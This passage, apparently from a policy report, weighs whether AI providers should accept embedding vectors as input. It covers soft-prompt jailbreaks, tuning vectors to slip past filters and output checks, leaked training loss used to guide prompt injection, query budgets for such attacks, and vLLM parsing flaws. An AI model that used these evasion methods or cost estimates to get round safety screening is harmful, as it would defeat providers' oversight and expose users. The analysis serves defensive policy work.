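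A training service can also leak information that helps with other attacks. The same survey describes work by Labunets and co-authors, who built prompt-injection attacks on closed models without seeing any weights, using the training loss that a fine-tuning service reports to customers. The loss measures how unlikely a given answer is under the model, which is the information needed to guide a search for attack text. A soft-prompt service that shows customers a detailed training curve could leak the same information.

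Providers can also try to repair a model after a customer has trained it. The existing method Lisa adds safety data during fine-tuning, but *Safety at One Shot* argues that this takes large curated datasets and a lot of computation. The paper instead proposes patching the fine-tuned model with a single example. A provider that stores its customers' soft prompts could test and repair them in a similar way, but it can't do this for new vectors sent with each request.

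OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to start new jobs. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with those models on 14 January. OpenAI gives no safety reason for this. A new soft-prompt service on its platform would have added little a year ago, but would soon restore a kind of access that customers had lost.

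### Requests that nobody can read

Accepting vectors makes it harder for a provider to screen requests, review them later and reproduce problems, since these tasks rely on the request's text.

A text filter can't reliably check a vector, because the tokens nearest to it can be misleading. The provider could train a filter that takes vectors as input, or prompt the model to describe its input. An attacker can then tune the vectors to pass the filter or produce an innocent description, in addition to achieving the original goal. None of the work discussed here tests how much harder that second goal makes the attacker's search.

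Vectors also make logs larger and harder to review. A request of 500 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes as text but about 4.1 megabytes as vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits, roughly 2,000 times as much. A reviewer who opens the file sees only numbers. Images are an intermediate case because a reviewer can look at them, but a carefully altered image may look ordinary or like random noise.

Accepting vectors also makes reports of abuse harder to check. Someone who gets a harmful reply from a chatbot can usually copy the conversation, and the provider can send the same words to the model again. But if the application placed a soft prompt before those words, the person reporting the problem may not know about it. To repeat the test, the provider needs the exact vectors and the same version of the model.

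A provider can also keep a collection of text jailbreaks and test every new model against them before release. Old vectors are of little use for this, because they rarely transfer to a new model and can't be used if the new model takes vectors of a different length. Honest customers would have the same problem and would have to retrain their vectors at every upgrade. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, so a customer would have to finish retraining within that time.

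Known attacks are also hard to block. In text, a filter can look for a jailbreak phrase that people copy from one another, but someone sending vectors can change every number slightly and get nearly the same effect. The provider could block everything close to a known harmful vector, but an attacker who searches again may find another harmful vector far from it.

Privacy tools use vectors to keep the host from reading a customer's input. If a customer hides a medical question this way, the host's safety staff can't read it either, and the host can't distinguish that customer from someone hiding a request for a weapon.

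### Ordinary flaws in the server software

Accepting vectors also creates risks unrelated to the model's behaviour, because the server has to open a file from the sender. vLLM's code for opening these files has had several flaws.

The first involved sparse tensors, a file format that saves space by storing only a table's non-zero numbers and their positions. To rebuild the table, the software writes each number at its listed position. vLLM didn't check that the positions were inside the table, so a malicious sender could list one outside it and overwrite some other part of the server's memory. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, says this could crash the server and might let the sender run their own code on it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018*, from an open database of software flaws, adds that anyone with access to the interface could exploit the flaw.

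vLLM's first fix didn't add the missing check. Seven weeks after the original record, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) reported that the fix had only switched vector input off by default, so any operator who turned it on was still exposed to crashes. Version 0.13.0 added the check. The same flaw received a second CVE number in June, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026). The January advisory scored it 8.8 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker could read or alter data as well as stop the service. NIST's analysis in June counted only the loss of service.

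NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) describes a weakness in the check itself. The check relied on a setting shared by the whole program, and uploads processed at the same moment could interfere with that setting. An invalid file could then pass unchecked.

MITRE's *vLLM denial of service via prompt embeds on M-RoPE models* (2026) describes a separate flaw that could be exploited without a malformed file. It affected models that use M-RoPE, a scheme for encoding positions in text, images and video. Any authorised user could shut down the whole server by sending one of these models a request containing only vectors. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of this flaw when the entry appeared in July.

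| Record | Cause | Effect | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | No check on positions in sparse files | Crash, possibly running the attacker's code | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1, which switched the feature off by default |
| GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj, later CVE-2026-56340 | The same check, still missing when the feature was on | Crash, possibly corrupted memory | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | 0.13.0 |
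| CVE-2026-55514 | Vector-only requests to M-RoPE models | Shutdown of the whole server | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-73557 | Simultaneous uploads interfering with the check | An invalid file reaches the unsafe step | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | 0.26.0 |

Image embeddings of the wrong shape could also crash the server, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019*. Until version 0.20.0, according to NixOS's security tracker, a text prompt could do the same by spelling out the special markers that stand for images. The sparse-file flaws would be easy to avoid with an interface that accepts only a plain list of numbers with a fixed shape, because such a list has no stored positions for an attacker to falsify. Reading the input in a separate process would also limit the damage from a crash.

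### Limits on the vectors

A provider could cap each vector's length. This would block the very large vectors that worked against o1-mini and o1-preview regardless of how long the models reasoned, but attacks with capped vectors still worked against those models in a fair number of tests. A cap also doesn't stop attacks that barely change a request's original embeddings.

A provider could instead accept only mixtures of real tokens. The customer would send weights w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and the server would build the vector itself:

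v = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_|V| e_|V|,

where e₁ is the embedding of the first token, and so on. This sounds restrictive, but Llama 3 8B has 128,256 tokens and vectors of only 4,096 numbers. Unless all the embeddings happen to lie in a flat slice of the space, a customer can start at their average and move a short distance in any direction. That is enough for a gradual search, and Rando and colleagues' attack on Chameleon did work through mixtures of image codes.

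A tighter rule might allow two tokens per position, with their shares set in steps of 1%. Each position could then carry at most about 41 bits, compared with 65,536 bits for an unrestricted vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers. Reviewers could also see what the customer had sent, such as 60% "reset" and 40% "restart". The rule would leave little room for a hidden request, but nobody has tested whether attacks could work under it.

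Rounding every vector to its nearest token limits the risk most. It stopped Li and colleagues' attack completely, and the provider can screen the rounded text as it would any other. An attacker can still search for harmful text directly, but the interface no longer helps them.

Limiting the number of free positions is a weak defense. Schwinn and colleagues repeated their attack with a single soft token. By their looser, cumulative measure, it succeeded on every request for three models and on 99.4% of requests for Vicuna. Extra soft tokens helped on Llama 2 but made little difference on the others. These attacks used gradients, but a limit of one position also helps an attacker without gradients, who then has fewer numbers to tune. The main benefit of a limit is that certificates can cover a few marked positions if the harmful request itself is in the text.

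### Limits on training, replies and access

If the provider trains soft prompts on data it has screened, customers can't choose arbitrary vectors. The fine-tuning evidence suggests that the provider should also look for patterns across the whole dataset and test the trained soft prompt on harmful requests before releasing it.

Output checks work whatever the input was, so they are the most natural replacement for a text filter. But users could tune vectors to make the model reply in a code the checker doesn't recognise, and one attack on GPT-4's fine-tuning service did get past output classifiers. When the question arrives as vectors, the checker also has to judge the answer without knowing what was asked. A list of the doses at which a medicine becomes dangerous may be a proper answer to a nurse but not to someone who asked how to poison a relative, and the checker couldn't distinguish the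 two cases.

Hiding token probabilities slows a search by queries without preventing it. The provider must also hide equivalent signals elsewhere, including detailed training losses.

Rate limits work best when the service also hides probabilities. If a service reported probabilities and allowed 10,000 queries a day, the simple attack estimated earlier, with 20 soft tokens and about 737,000 queries, would take 74 days. With one soft token and the same nine steps, the attack would need about 37,000 queries and take less than four days. An attacker with 20 accounts could finish this smaller attack in a few hours, so the provider would have to watch for long series of similar vectors across accounts as well as count requests.

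Vetting customers makes it harder to open 20 accounts and gives the provider someone to hold responsible. It doesn't stop someone who steals a customer's login, or a customer who unknowingly passes on a soft prompt from a stranger. Enabling vectors only for trusted users, as vLLM advises, is a form of vetting.

| Limit | What developers lose | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on vector length | Little, if their adapters can learn to stay under the cap | Yes, with soft tokens, and some attacks still worked |
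| Mixtures of real tokens | Many outputs of other encoders and privacy tools | Not as an interface rule, though attacks on Chameleon used mixtures |
| Rounding to tokens | Every use that text doesn't already serve | Yes, against existing vector attacks |
| Few free positions | Detailed data from other encoders | Yes, and one position was enough for attackers with gradients |
| Provider training on screened data | Their own encoders and privacy tools | Only for fine-tuning |
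| Output checks | Replies that the host can't read | For text and fine-tuning, but not for uploaded vectors |
| Hidden token probabilities | The best signal for tuning by queries | No, the costs are estimates |
| Rate limits | Tuning by queries, and large jobs | No, the costs are estimates |
| Vetted customers | Quick or anonymous access, especially for small developers | No |

### The best case for each policy

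The case for refusing vectors is strongest for a closed frontier model that anyone can use. By accepting them, the provider would give up readable requests to support uses that customers can mostly get in other ways. The most valuable use, connecting new encoders, needs gradients that the interface doesn't supply. The possible harm is also greatest for such a model, because vectors might get past its training where text attacks have mostly failed. A provider that refuses vectors can easily accept them later, but withdrawing a feature that customers depend on is slow, as OpenAI's eight-month closure of fine-tuning illustrates. The main objection is that the same provider probably accepts images, which give attackers some of the same freedom.

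Restricted access suits the few customers for whom text is a poor substitute for vectors. A provider could work with a hospital to train an adapter for heart traces, then accept vectors only from that adapter, on a separate server and with output checks. It could also give an audit team access to both vectors and gradients under contract. With only a handful of such customers, staff can investigate each case of unusual use. The cost of this vetting would exclude many small developers, and nobody has measured how well it prevents misuse.

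Open access makes most sense for companies that host open-weight models. An attacker can download the same model, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning it would do more harm than attacking its embeddings. Refusing vectors would therefore stop honest customers from using their encoders and privacy tools while barely hindering the attacker. The host would still need to keep its software up to date and check the replies. This argument is weaker for models so large that few people can run them, because the host then supplies the hardware an attacker lacks. Hossain and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.
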